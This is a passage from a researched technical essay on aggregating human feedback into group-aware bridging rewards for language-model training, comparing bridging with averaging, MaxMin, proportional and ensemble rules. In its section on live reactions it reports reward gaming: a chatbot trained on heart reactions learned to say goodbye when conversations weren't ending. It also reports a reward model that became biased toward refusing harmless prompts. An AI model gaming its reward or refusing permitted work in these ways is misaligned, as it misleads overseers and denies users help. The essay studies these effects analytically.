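With two groups, the product for X is larger than the product for Y whenever $p_A + p_B > 1$. This is a majority vote in which both groups have equal weight. The worst-group score gives the same winner, because the lower of $p_A$ and $p_B$ exceeds the lower of $1-p_A$ and $1-p_B$ under the same condition. With three groups of equal size, the product can be higher for the option that a minority prefers. If 99% of one group and 25% of each of the others prefer X, the product for X is 11 times the product for Y, although slightly more than half of all raters prefer Y.

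Multiplying approval rates limits how much one group can contribute, because a rate can't exceed 100%, whereas odds have no upper limit. When a group's preference for X rises from 95% to 99%, its odds rise from 19 to 99, which is enough to offset strong opposition from other groups.

The developer could instead estimate each group's utilities and multiply them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example in which this identifies a compromise that pooled comparisons do not. Half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons show a three-way tie, but the product of the two halves' utilities is highest for B.

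But comparisons only determine differences between utilities, so the developer has to choose where zero is. The same paper notes that this choice can change which model wins. The differences of +3 and −2 are enough to show this:

| | Utility of X (A, B) | Utility of Y (A, B) | Product for X | Product for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 1 | 2, 3 | 5 | 6 |
| After adding 2 to each | 7, 3 | 4, 5 | 21 | 20 |

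Y wins in the first row and X wins in the second, and we could not determine which row is right from any number of further comparisons between X and Y.

The simplest fix is to ask raters, after they compare two answers, whether each one is acceptable. This takes two more clicks per comparison and gives the developer ordinary approval votes. Alternatively, raters can compare every output with a fixed reference answer, and the developer can use the share of a group that prefers the output as that group's approval rate for it.

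The reference should be a barely acceptable answer. If its utility is 0 on the original scale above, X gets approval rates of 99% and 73%, and Y gets 88% and 95%. Y wins because the product of its approval rates is 0.84, compared with 0.73 for X. If both groups instead give the reference a utility of 4, the products fall to 0.035 for X and 0.032 for Y, and X wins. When few raters prefer any answer to the reference, approval rates behave much like odds, so the product ranks answers in roughly the same order as the sum of their utilities.

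### How much a preference matters

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that removing an obvious spelling mistake or removing dangerous medical advice will each make nearly everyone prefer the corrected answer. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives both improvements the same large utility difference. Group A's +3 could come from a typing error in Y, while group B's −2 could come from a serious objection to X.

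Researchers have proved that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model people would like best. Two people can make the same choice on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so they would want different models even though their data would be identical.

Whitfill and Slocum address this problem by asking raters how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected these hypothetical amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses and divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, so that raters who named larger amounts didn't have more influence. Raters reported that each judgement took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

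In one test, two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the rater's choice in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for direct preference optimisation (DPO) on plain comparisons. In ordinary chatbot training, training on the amounts raised the win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 3.8% to 5.9%, which is a large relative gain but still a low win rate.

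The amounts suit Whitfill and Slocum's problem of satisfying one developer's preferences across many prompts, but they don't restore the zero point. If they are added up, group A's strong preference can still override group B's objection, and dividing by each rater's standard deviation assumes that everyone cares equally about the model's answers overall. A developer could use the amounts to decide which prompts deserve the most weight, and use separate approval votes to protect each group.

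### Ratings and the cut-off for approval

The developer has to decide which ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 count as approval, because the scale doesn't set a zero point between approval and disapproval. Suppose ten raters from each group rate two outputs.

| Output and group | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 3 | Rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, group A | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| X, group B | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Y, group A | 4 | 5 | 1 |
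| Y, group B | 4 | 4 | 2 |

X has more enthusiasts and more opponents, while many raters find Y merely adequate. The ranking depends on what the developer does with the 3s (these scores leave out the pseudocounts):

| Treatment of a 3 | GAC of X | GAC of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Response without approval | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Approval | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| No response | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Coding a 3 as a Polis "pass" gives the first row, because Polis counts a pass as a response but not as an approval. This is the only one of the three codings that makes X win, though a developer might think of it as the neutral choice.

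Raters also use scales differently. Suppose two groups have the same opinions, but group B rates every output one point lower than group A. If 20% of group A give an output a 5 and 40% give it a 4, counting ratings of 4 or more as approval produces approval rates of 60% in group A and 20% in group B. The GAC is then 0.12, instead of the 0.36 it would be if both groups used the scale the same way.

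Differences in how strictly people rate can even create the groups. Polis subtracts each column's average from the vote matrix, but not the average of each row, which holds one rater's votes. Strict raters will therefore tend to land on one side of the map and generous raters on the other. The clustering would then divide raters by strictness, and a high GAC would show only that an output pleases both strict and generous raters.

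The usual way to correct for differences in raters' strictness is to subtract each rater's own average and count anything above it as approval. This also removes the zero point between approval and disapproval, so a rater who found every answer bad would appear to approve about half of them.

It is better to find each rater's own cut-off. The developer can ask for both a rating and a yes-or-no judgement on a few dozen shared items. If a rater accepts most items they rate 3 or higher and rejects most of those they rate lower, the developer uses 3 as the cut-off for that rater's other ratings. This still discards the difference between a 3 and a 5.

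If the data is old and the developer can't ask the raters again, they can calculate GAC at every reasonable cut-off and keep only the pairs of outputs whose order never changes. This would exclude the pair X and Y. Some datasets contain both comparisons and ratings, and *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) studies how to combine them. Comparisons can show which of two equally rated outputs a rater prefers, while ratings show roughly how good each output is.

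### Written critiques and edits

Suppose a rater writes that an answer in favour of a car-free city centre would be fine if it explained how disabled people would get there. Recording this as "disagree" leaves out the condition, so the data doesn't show that one more sentence might win the rater over.

Reasons also show whether a compromise is possible. If both groups reject an answer because of the same factual error, correcting the error may satisfy everyone. If one group finds the answer too cautious and the other finds it too blunt, no single revision will satisfy both. The votes, and therefore the GAC, are the same in both cases.

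An edit is more specific because it shows what the rater would change. But it establishes only that the rater prefers the new version to the old one. Like other comparisons, it has no zero point, so it doesn't show whether the rater finds either version acceptable. The rater may have fixed the worst sentence and given up on the rest. Counting an edit as approval of the new version would be similar to how Polis records authors as agreeing with their own statements. The developer should ask the editor whether the edited answer is now acceptable, then show it to raters from the other groups.

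### Extracting yes-or-no principles from comments

In *RLBFF* (Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) developed a way to keep some of the raters' reasons. A language model reads a rater's comment and extracts principles that the response either satisfies or doesn't, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The researchers chose yes-or-no answers partly because raters have different ideas of what separates a 3 from a 4.

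They started with a dataset of 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three written comments per response. More than 7,000 people had written the comments. The extraction worked as follows:

1. The language model DeepSeek V3 listed the principles in each comment, quoted the supporting passage, and marked each principle "yes", "no" or "partially".
2. The researchers removed principles whose quoted passage did not plausibly come from the comment.
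3. They dropped every "partially", which was 13.8% of the principles, because words like "slightly" mean different things to different people.
4. They kept a principle only if each of the other raters had raised a similar one.

The last step removed by far the most principles, leaving about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million, or roughly 33,000 if matching ones are counted once.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the results against the original comments. Their majority verdict matched the extracted principle and answer 88.9% of the time, although they agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

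An error rate of one in nine, though tolerable for many purposes, distorts GAC. If the errors reverse answers at random, they narrow the gap in scores between outputs that bridge the groups and outputs that divide them. An output with a true approval rate of 90% in each of two groups would appear to have 81%, and its GAC would fall from 0.81 to 0.66. An output that one group unanimously approves and the other unanimously rejects would rise from 0 to 0.10.

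The extracted principles produced good reward models. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer, one scored 83.6%, compared with 78.5% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the scores were 76.3% and 68.9%. However, the researchers gave their model a principle suited to each category of test question. When they used the principle "accuracy of information" for every category, its JudgeBench score fell to 70.9%, so most of the advantage there came from matching the principle to the category.

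Wang and colleagues also used a slower version of the reward model to train Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Qwen3-32B's score on the second version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6.

The final filter is a problem for bridging because it keeps only what all three raters mention, whichever groups they belong to, and so removes most minority concerns. If a fifth of raters care whether an answer works with a screen reader and always mention it, all three raters will mention it for fewer than 1% of responses. A developer should instead find the principles that raters within each group share, and keep them even if they matter to only one group.

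Most cells in a matrix of extracted principles are still empty, because a rater who doesn't mention accuracy, for example, can't be counted as having judged the answer accurate. The developer can fill them by turning the principles into yes-or-no questions and asking raters from every group to answer them. This costs more, but it produces real votes and lets raters correct principles that the language model misunderstood.

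### Votes predicted by language models

Language models can also predict how someone would vote on a statement that person has never seen. Revel and Pénigaud describe Generative Social Choice, a system in which one model condenses participants' opinions into fifty items and predicts whether each participant would agree with each item. The system then clusters participants using these predictions, so both the votes and the groups are estimates.

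Remesh uses the STUMP model, which Konya, Qiu and colleagues presented in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*. STUMP combines a language model with a latent factor model, which describes each person and each statement with a few numbers. Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because always guessing "agree" is right 80% of the time on a statement with 80% approval.

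*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) measured how well a person's own writing predicts which statements they prefer. It used 11 datasets from Polis, Remesh and opinion surveys, with 1,462 participants. Each test paired something a participant had written with two statements they had rated differently, and the task was to predict which one they preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time.

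The researchers represented each text as an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and picked the statement whose embedding was closer to that of the participant's text. The best standard model they tested was right 65.2% of the time. But people who share an opinion often use the same words, so the model might have been matching only words.

To check this, they had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts in two ways. One version kept most of the wording and reversed the opinion, for instance by changing "legal" to "illegal". The other kept the opinion and changed the wording. On 875 such cases, the best model fell to 48.3%, and three other widely used models scored between 6% and 27%. A developer who used those models to group raters could easily group raters with opposing views together because they use the same words.

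| Method | Ordinary cases | Cases where wording and opinion conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard embedding | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Same embedding, further trained on conflicting examples | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Same embedding, adjusted using votes on the topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

Extra training nearly solved the problem of misleading wording but improved ordinary predictions by only 3.4 percentage points. Votes on the topic helped more, and about 50 labelled examples were enough to outperform the version without votes. Text can therefore supplement a small number of votes, but it is a poor substitute for votes when there are none. The researchers warn against basing binding decisions on such embeddings.

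Errors also differ between groups. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), a language model predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive groups best, and did worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum. It never predicted that a group would abstain. A GAC score based on such predictions would be least reliable for the groups most likely to object, and would miss their "pass" votes.

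The developer can measure and partly correct these errors by collecting some real votes from each group. Let $s$ be the share of a group's real approvals that the model predicts correctly, and $t$ the share of its other responses that the model predicts correctly. If the true approval rate is $p$, the predicted rate $q$ will be

$$q = s\,p + (1-t)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

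Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of group B's approvals but only 70% of its other responses. An output with 20% approval in group B will appear to have 42%. If 90% of group A approve it, its GAC will be 0.38 instead of 0.18. The formula recovers the 20% if the model's error rates on this output match those on the outputs with real votes.

That condition often fails for unusual outputs, and the correction magnifies random error. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists as an open problem how to get a reliable margin of error for results that include predicted votes. Until there is a solution, a developer should use predictions to choose which outputs to show raters next, and real votes for the final comparison wherever possible.

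### Reactions in a live product

User behaviour is the most plentiful kind of feedback and the least like a vote. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart-shaped "love" reactions that people can leave on Meta AI's messages. They coded a message with a heart as 1 and every other message as 0, so a 0 can mean that the user disliked the message, thought it was fine, or never uses reactions.

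Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples in which 10% had one, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. They then trained three chatbots on this reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving this reward a different weight in each.

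| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbots' tone also became more cheerful. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the most heavily trained chatbot learned to say goodbye when the conversation wasn't ending. The reward model also penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalty on refusals.

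A developer who wanted a bridging score from hearts would have to deal with different reaction habits. Suppose members of group $g$ leave a heart on a fixed fraction $h_g$ of the messages they like. The product of the groups' heart rates is then

$$\prod_g h_g\,p_g = \Big(\prod_g h_g\Big)\Big(\prod_g p_g\Big)$$

The first factor is the same for every output, so the ranking by GAC is still correct. The ranking by worst-group score can be wrong. If group A likes 40% of messages and reacts to 0.5% of those, its heart rate is 0.2%. If group B likes 80% and reacts to 0.1% of those, its rate is 0.08%, so group B looks less satisfied even though it likes twice as many messages.

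The fraction varies, however. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and at the end of conversations. If one group mostly uses the chatbot for companionship and the other for programming, the product mainly rewards whatever prompts hearts in each setting. Comparing outputs within the same kind of conversation reduces this problem.

Polis's pseudocounts also fail at such low rates. They treat an unseen output as having 50% approval, when a typical message has a heart rate of 0.1%. An output that one person has seen and not reacted to gets an estimate of 33%, while one that 1,000 people have seen and one has hearted gets 0.2%. The developer should start from each group's usual heart rate instead. Predictions from a model trained on data with 10% hearts also need correcting, because the odds of a heart in that data are about 111 times the usual odds.

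### Rewards from conversations

Users also reveal what they think of an answer in their next message, for example by pointing out a mistake. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used such messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

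A language model sorted the messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers treated a relevant follow-up question as a mildly positive sign, recovered some more positive cases from neighbouring messages, and excluded the remaining neutral messages, whereas Han and colleagues counted the absence of praise as a 0. This left about 186,000 examples on a four-level scale. Their reward model predicts the probability of exceeding each level, so the levels need not be equally far apart.

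The resulting 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as standard reward models on several benchmarks, and better on some that test factual accuracy. With the same amount of data, models trained on feedback from ten times as many users did better. This supports collecting feedback from many users, but it doesn't show that the model represents their disagreements.

Some users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, and the researchers corrected only 572 labels that had counted such refusals as bad answers. The smaller version of the model then preferred a justified refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But the correction also biased it towards refusals, and its accuracy on harmless prompts, where it should prefer a helpful answer, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

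Excluding neutral messages avoids counting silence as rejection, but the people who comment may differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of users in each of two groups are satisfied with an answer, and 2% of those satisfied users say so. If 30% of dissatisfied users in group A complain but only 5% in group B do, the approval rate among commenters would be 9% in group A and 38% in group B, even though the two groups are equally satisfied.

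Collecting more conversations won't correct for differences in who chooses to comment, so the developer needs to ask a random sample of users directly whether an answer was acceptable, and record who declines to respond. These votes show how often satisfied and dissatisfied people in each group comment, so the developer can reweight the comments from users outside the sample.

The hearts and conversations don't show which opinion group a user belongs to, and usually only one user sees each response. The developer can use votes on anchor items to assign some users to groups, then train a separate predictor of satisfaction for each group.

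| Feedback | Assumption that fails | Repair | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | Preferring an answer means approving it | Ask whether each answer is acceptable, or compare it with a fixed reference | The result depends on the reference, and strength of feeling is missing |
| Willingness to pay | A large amount can stand in for approval | Use amounts to weight prompts, with separate approval votes | The amounts are hypothetical, and scaling assumes everyone cares equally |
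| Ratings | A given number means the same to every rater | Find each rater's cut-off from yes-or-no judgements on shared items | Differences above and below the cut-off |
| Critiques | One vote can carry the reasons and conditions | Extract yes-or-no principles and ask every group about them | Partial agreement, unusual concerns and extraction errors |
| Edits | The editor approves the edited answer | Ask the editor, then show the edit to other groups | The reasons for the change, unless the editor gives them |
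| Predicted votes | Errors are small and equal across groups | Check against real votes from each group and correct the rates | Errors on unusual outputs, and no reliable margin of error |
| Reactions | No reaction means no approval | Compare similar conversations, estimate rates by group, and keep separate safety and helpfulness rewards | Users who never react, and rewards for tone over substance |
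| Follow-up messages | People who comment resemble those who don't | Exclude neutral messages and survey a random sample of users | Users who ignore the survey, and complaints about justified refusals |

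## How bridging compares with other rules, and the objections to it

Group-aware consensus (GAC) is only one way to turn approval votes from every opinion group into a training target. The car-free city example shows how much the rules can differ. Of its 100 raters, 70 prefer answer A (close the centre) and 30 prefer answer B (keep it open). Everyone accepts answer C, which gives the arguments for both.

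| Rule | What training aims for | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging comparisons | The answer that wins the largest share of all comparisons | A |
| Averaging approval votes | The answer that most raters approve | C |
| Majority labels | The answer that wins the most majority votes | A |
| Worst-off group's reward | The highest reward for the least satisfied group | C |
| Proportional alignment | Each answer about as often as its share of supporters | A 54%, B 23%, C 23% |
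| Ensemble | Several models that disagree as often as the raters do | For example, A from one model and B from another |
| GAC | The highest product of the groups' approval rates | C |

Pooled comparisons favour A, but pooled approval votes favour C, just as GAC does. Some of bridging's apparent advantage therefore comes from asking raters whether an answer is acceptable. Average approval and GAC disagree about outputs like P in the earlier example, which had 70% approval overall but none in the smaller group.

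### Averages and majority labels

The usual reward model pools comparisons from all raters. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

A developer with several judgements per comparison can keep only the majority's choice instead of pooling them all. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that the reward model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. An answer that beats every other therefore always comes first, which pooling doesn't guarantee. Most comparisons have only one label anyway, which Xiao and colleagues think helps explain why RLHF works well in practice.

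Majority labels can serve minorities worse than averaging does. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats both other answers by 60 to 40, so majority labels put it first, although 40 raters rank it last. Y wins 70% of its comparisons and X wins 60%, so averaging puts first Y, which no rater ranks last.

Majority labels also discard how close each vote was. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) reports the average share of annotators who sided with the majority in four datasets. That share was 84% for summaries of Reddit posts but only 63% for MultiPref, where majority labels would leave out more than a third of the judgements.

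### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, learns a reward $r_g$ for each group and trains the model $\pi$ to make the lowest average reward as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r_g(y) \,\right]$$

Unlike a bridging reward, MaxMin-RLHF averages over answers before it compares the groups. If A and B were the only answers available, MaxMin-RLHF would give each one half the time, whether the groups had 70 and 30 members or 99 and 1. A bridging reward would score both answers near 0 and give the model little guidance.

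*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways of combining group rewards, using 2,554 survey questions from the Pew Research Center and treating each country as a group. In one task, the language model Gemma-2B-it ranked the answer options to a question, and each country's reward depended on how well the ranking matched a prediction of that country's opinions.

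Three of the rules used the lowest, highest or average reward. The fourth was adaptive and gave more weight to countries the model had served badly so far:

$$r = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the number of countries, and the weights $\alpha_g$ add up to 1. With two countries whose past scores are 0.5 and 0.6, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the countries' rewards are already similar, the rule uses a plain average.

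The table shows the results when the researchers trained and tested the model on a Borda-style score. With four options, this score gives 0.4 for getting first place right, 0.3 for second, 0.2 for third and 0.1 for fourth.

| Rule | Average over countries | Lowest country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
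| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and the best fairness index. But the fairness index measures only how similar the countries' scores are, so a model that served every country equally badly would get a perfect 1. Plain averaging had the highest score for the worst-off country. The paper's text lists the adaptive rule as highest on that measure, but the figure it gives, 0.61, is the average in the paper's table.

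Training on the minimum gave the lowest worst-country score in this test, even though the minimum is meant to protect the worst-off country. It was also never the best on this measure when the researchers trained on two other ranking rewards. One possible reason is that the minimum takes its signal from one country at a time, so errors in that country's predictions matter more. However, the differences are small, and the table has no margins of error. The researchers tested only one small model on multiple-choice questions and did not test a product-based rule like GAC.

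Bakker and colleagues' selection rules had no advantage on the measures they were designed to improve either. Neither experiment rules out a benefit on more divisive questions, but a formula designed to protect the worst-off group may not do so after training.

### Proportional rules

A proportional rule aims to give each view its share of the model's answers. Kim and colleagues estimate these shares from comparisons alone, without knowing who belongs to which group. For each answer $i$, they find its worst result against any rival:

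$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j), \qquad \pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Raters who rank an answer first prefer it to every rival, so their share can't exceed $u_i$. In the car-free city example, the limits are 0.7 for A and 0.3 each for B and C. Dividing each limit by their sum, 1.3, gives the probabilities in the table at the start of this section.

C gets 23% because the comparisons can't show that no rater ranks it first. They would be the same if 40 raters ranked the answers A, C, B, 30 ranked them C, A, B, and 30 ranked them B, A, C, so the method allows for both possibilities. It gives C no credit for being acceptable to everyone, because this kind of proportionality depends only on first choices.

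Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often a model's choice beat a random film, and they measured proportionality, which is how closely each film's probability matched the share of people who ranked it first. A proportionality score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model never chose at least one person's favourite. Standard RLHF won 77.8% of comparisons but scored 0 for proportionality. The proportional rule won 59.9% and scored 0.49. A setting called $\beta$ moves the rule gradually between these two results.

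The trade-off was smaller when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model, was trained for simulated groups that preferred different styles. The new rule had a proportionality of 0.50 and a win rate of 84.0%, compared with 0.38 and 84.8% for direct preference optimisation (DPO). For groups that differed in expertise, proportionality was only 0.14 with the new rule and 0.13 with DPO. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the outputs, so these figures may not hold for human raters.

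Proportionality also makes sense for choosing a set of items, such as the principles in a constitution. *Generative Social Choice* (Parkes, Procaccia and colleagues, 2023) develops a process for selecting written statements with this kind of guarantee. A basic version is called justified representation. If 100 raters choose five principles, it requires that in any group of 20 who all approve the same principle, at least one rater approves something on the final list.

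Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared such rules with bridging on data from Remesh, where Americans had answered questions about protests and voted on one another's answers. The bridging rule took each answer's lowest score from any political group and selected the answers for which that score was highest. For each rule, the researchers counted the participants who approved none of the selected answers.

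On the two most controversial questions, bridging left out fewer people than choosing the most popular answers, which did no better than choosing at random. But bridging usually left out more people than the proportional rules did, especially when the list was short. The most popular answers tend to please the same people, and answers with broad support across groups can have the same problem. Bridging did best at finding a single answer that every political group supported.

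Remesh predicts many of its votes, but the researchers found the same pattern in data from a British online citizens' assembly with no missing votes. This gives developers a good reason to select principles as a set. They could use GAC to choose the first few, then fill the remaining places with principles supported by raters who support none of those already chosen.

### Ensembles and personal models

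Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose training several reward models that disagree as often as people do. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The method doesn't require records of which annotator gave which judgement, so it can use datasets that are unsuitable for GAC.

The first reward model learns from the annotators' split, and each later one learns from the remaining errors. The researchers compared ensembles of these models with the best possible single model that always chooses the majority's answer. On a 70–30 split, that single model has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09, while two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can have an error of 0. Ensembles of two to four models beat the single model on all four datasets, and gains levelled off at about six models.

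A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split, because it outputs probabilities. The ensemble has an advantage when the developer trains a separate language model on each reward. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users every model's answer, choosing the model that suits the user, or picking a model at random according to the ensemble's weights.

Because comparisons alone can't reveal the actual camps, a reward model in the ensemble may represent a combination of views that nobody holds.

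A personal model would go further and learn what each user likes. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers, and they deliberately keep their ensembles small. They also write that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested issues. Bridging could help choose that answer, while an ensemble or personal model is better for poems, style and other matters where users don't need to share one answer.

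### Vague answers

The most common worry about bridging is that it rewards answers that say very little, like the vaguest principles in the Public constitution.

In October 2026, Dong and colleagues reported a test of this idea on four Polis datasets. They define a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in particular cases. For example, raters might consider whether "Streets should serve everyone fairly" permits a ban on delivery vans. If a share $x$ of the raters says that it does, the disagreement is

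$$4x(1-x)$$

Each case scores 1 if raters split evenly and 0.36 if 90% of them agree. The ambiguity score is the average over many cases. Language models wrote 40 to 60 cases for each dataset and played 30 raters with different backgrounds.

None of the four datasets showed a stable positive link between ambiguity and the worst-group score. In the Austrian consultation on energy, more ambiguous statements tended to have slightly lower worst-group scores, with a rank correlation between −0.14 and −0.30 across a range of minimum vote counts per statement.

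The researchers also examined statements written by the Habermas Machine for groups that started out divided. As ambiguity increased, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the share who disagreed changed little. An approval vote counts slight and strong agreement alike, so GAC would miss much of the drop in strong agreement.

The study is evidence against the idea that vague statements generally bridge better, but it is weaker evidence about training. The simulated ambiguity scores correlated at only 0.48 with human ones in a check on 20 university speech policies. The Polis participants were also not trying to maximise a bridging score. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a high reward, so it may produce empty answers that score higher than anything people wrote in a consultation.

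A developer can make bridging less likely to reward answers that avoid the question by also asking raters, "Does this answer deal with what the user asked?" If too few raters in any group say yes, the answer gets no bridging reward. This test should apply to the answer's content, so that a clear explanation of both sides can still pass.

### Vetoes and manipulation

A coordinated bloc can exploit the veto that GAC gives to small groups by forming a group of its own.

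Suppose 950 raters form two equal groups, and in each group 80% approve output V and 40% approve output W. A bloc of 50 more raters wants W to win, so its members all approve W and don't approve V. The result depends on whether the clustering puts the bloc in a separate group.

| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 76% | 43% |
| GAC if the bloc is split between the two groups | 0.58 | 0.18 |
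| GAC if the bloc forms a third group | 0.012 | 0.157 |

If 5% of the raters form their own group, they can reverse the order of the two outputs. If the developer trains on log GAC at $\beta = 1$ and the starting model produces both outputs equally often, the trained model produces W 93% of the time.

The bloc can try to get its own group by voting identically on the other items and rejecting statements that nearly everyone else supports. This puts its members close together on the map and far from other voters. It may not work, because Polis uses only two dimensions and a small bloc may have too little influence on either.

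Another tactic is to imitate the opposing group. In the earlier example, output P had a GAC of 0.031 when all 70 members of group A approved it and all 30 members of group B rejected it. If ten supporters of P join and vote like group B on everything else, the clustering will probably put them in group B. That would raise P's approval there to 25% and its GAC to 0.26.

Weighting groups by size reduces the power of a small bloc. With the size-weighted geometric mean, V scores 0.66 and W scores 0.42 even if the bloc has its own group. The main dilemma with vetoes is that the same change also reduces the influence of a sincere minority of 5%, and the votes on V don't distinguish that minority from the bloc. A developer who wants to protect small groups has to control who can become a rater, for example by recruiting at random, checking identities and assigning outputs to raters instead of letting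 them choose.

People can manipulate other rules too. In the film experiment, Kim and colleagues let one group at a time misreport its preferences. The probability of the group's favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning (which looks for a model that no other model can beat in a majority of comparisons), and less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with $\beta = 1$. Kim and colleagues also prove that with $\beta = 0$, a group with 30% of the population cannot push its favourite above a probability of 65%. GAC has no comparable limit, as the bloc of 50 shows. There seem to be no published measurements of how often people manipulate bridging systems in practice.

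### Minorities too small to form a group

An output can have a very high GAC and still be unusable for a minority that the clustering misses. Suppose 4% of the raters use screen readers and are spread evenly across two opinion groups. An output with a layout that screen readers can't handle might have 96% approval in both groups and a GAC of 0.92. A plainer version that works for everybody, but that 10% of each group rejects as dull, would score 0.81 and rank below it.

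Averaging leads to the same mistake, with 96% against 90%, and so does majority labelling. With bridging, though, the claim that an output has the support of "every group" can hide the problem.

Proportional rules help a small group only if the list of principles is long enough. Under justified representation, 4% of the raters have a guaranteed claim to a principle only if the list has at least 25. An ensemble of reward models can include one for a small minority, but Halpern and colleagues limit the number of models and describe a way to remove those that disagree with the population unusually often. The removal is meant to exclude extreme views, but it could also exclude a small group with unusual needs.

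A developer who already knows about such a group should recruit enough of its members and score their approval separately. For needs like accessibility, a fixed requirement is better than a vote, because people who don't use a screen reader have no reason to notice that an answer doesn't work with one. For groups nobody has thought of, written comments are more useful than approval rates, since one person can report a problem that the other raters can't see.

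### Agreement and truth

Bridging does not protect against mistakes that both groups share, such as mistaking a fluent health note for an accurate one. It can also do worse than averaging when only one group is mistaken. Suppose 70 raters in group A and 30 in group B judge two answers about a vaccine's safety.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Overall approval | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: the vaccine is safe | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
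| Misleading: experts are divided | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

GAC scores the misleading answer higher because it offends neither group. If the larger group were mistaken instead, averaging would be more likely than GAC to reward a falsehood.

The best response is to limit what bridging is used for. For factual questions, the developer can first check accuracy with reliable sources or experts, then apply the bridging score only to answers that pass. The score can then help the developer choose the clearest or least needlessly provocative wording. When a question mixes facts and values, like the one about the city centre, raters still have to judge the values.

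This leaves the problem of who chooses the experts and sources. A group that distrusts them may reject every accurate answer, but the model should still give one. The developer should tell users when an accuracy requirement has overridden the vote.

### Whether participants feel represented

*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) describes a randomised controlled trial that compared three ways of summarising a discussion. The first, Polis's current method, analyses opinion groups. The second, from social choice theory, aims to represent all perspectives. The third, from argumentation theory, aims to avoid contradictory comments within a perspective.

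People in a nationally representative sample judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social choice method's summaries consistently did better than Polis's. This fits Hafid and colleagues' finding that proportional rules usually left fewer people without an answer they approved.

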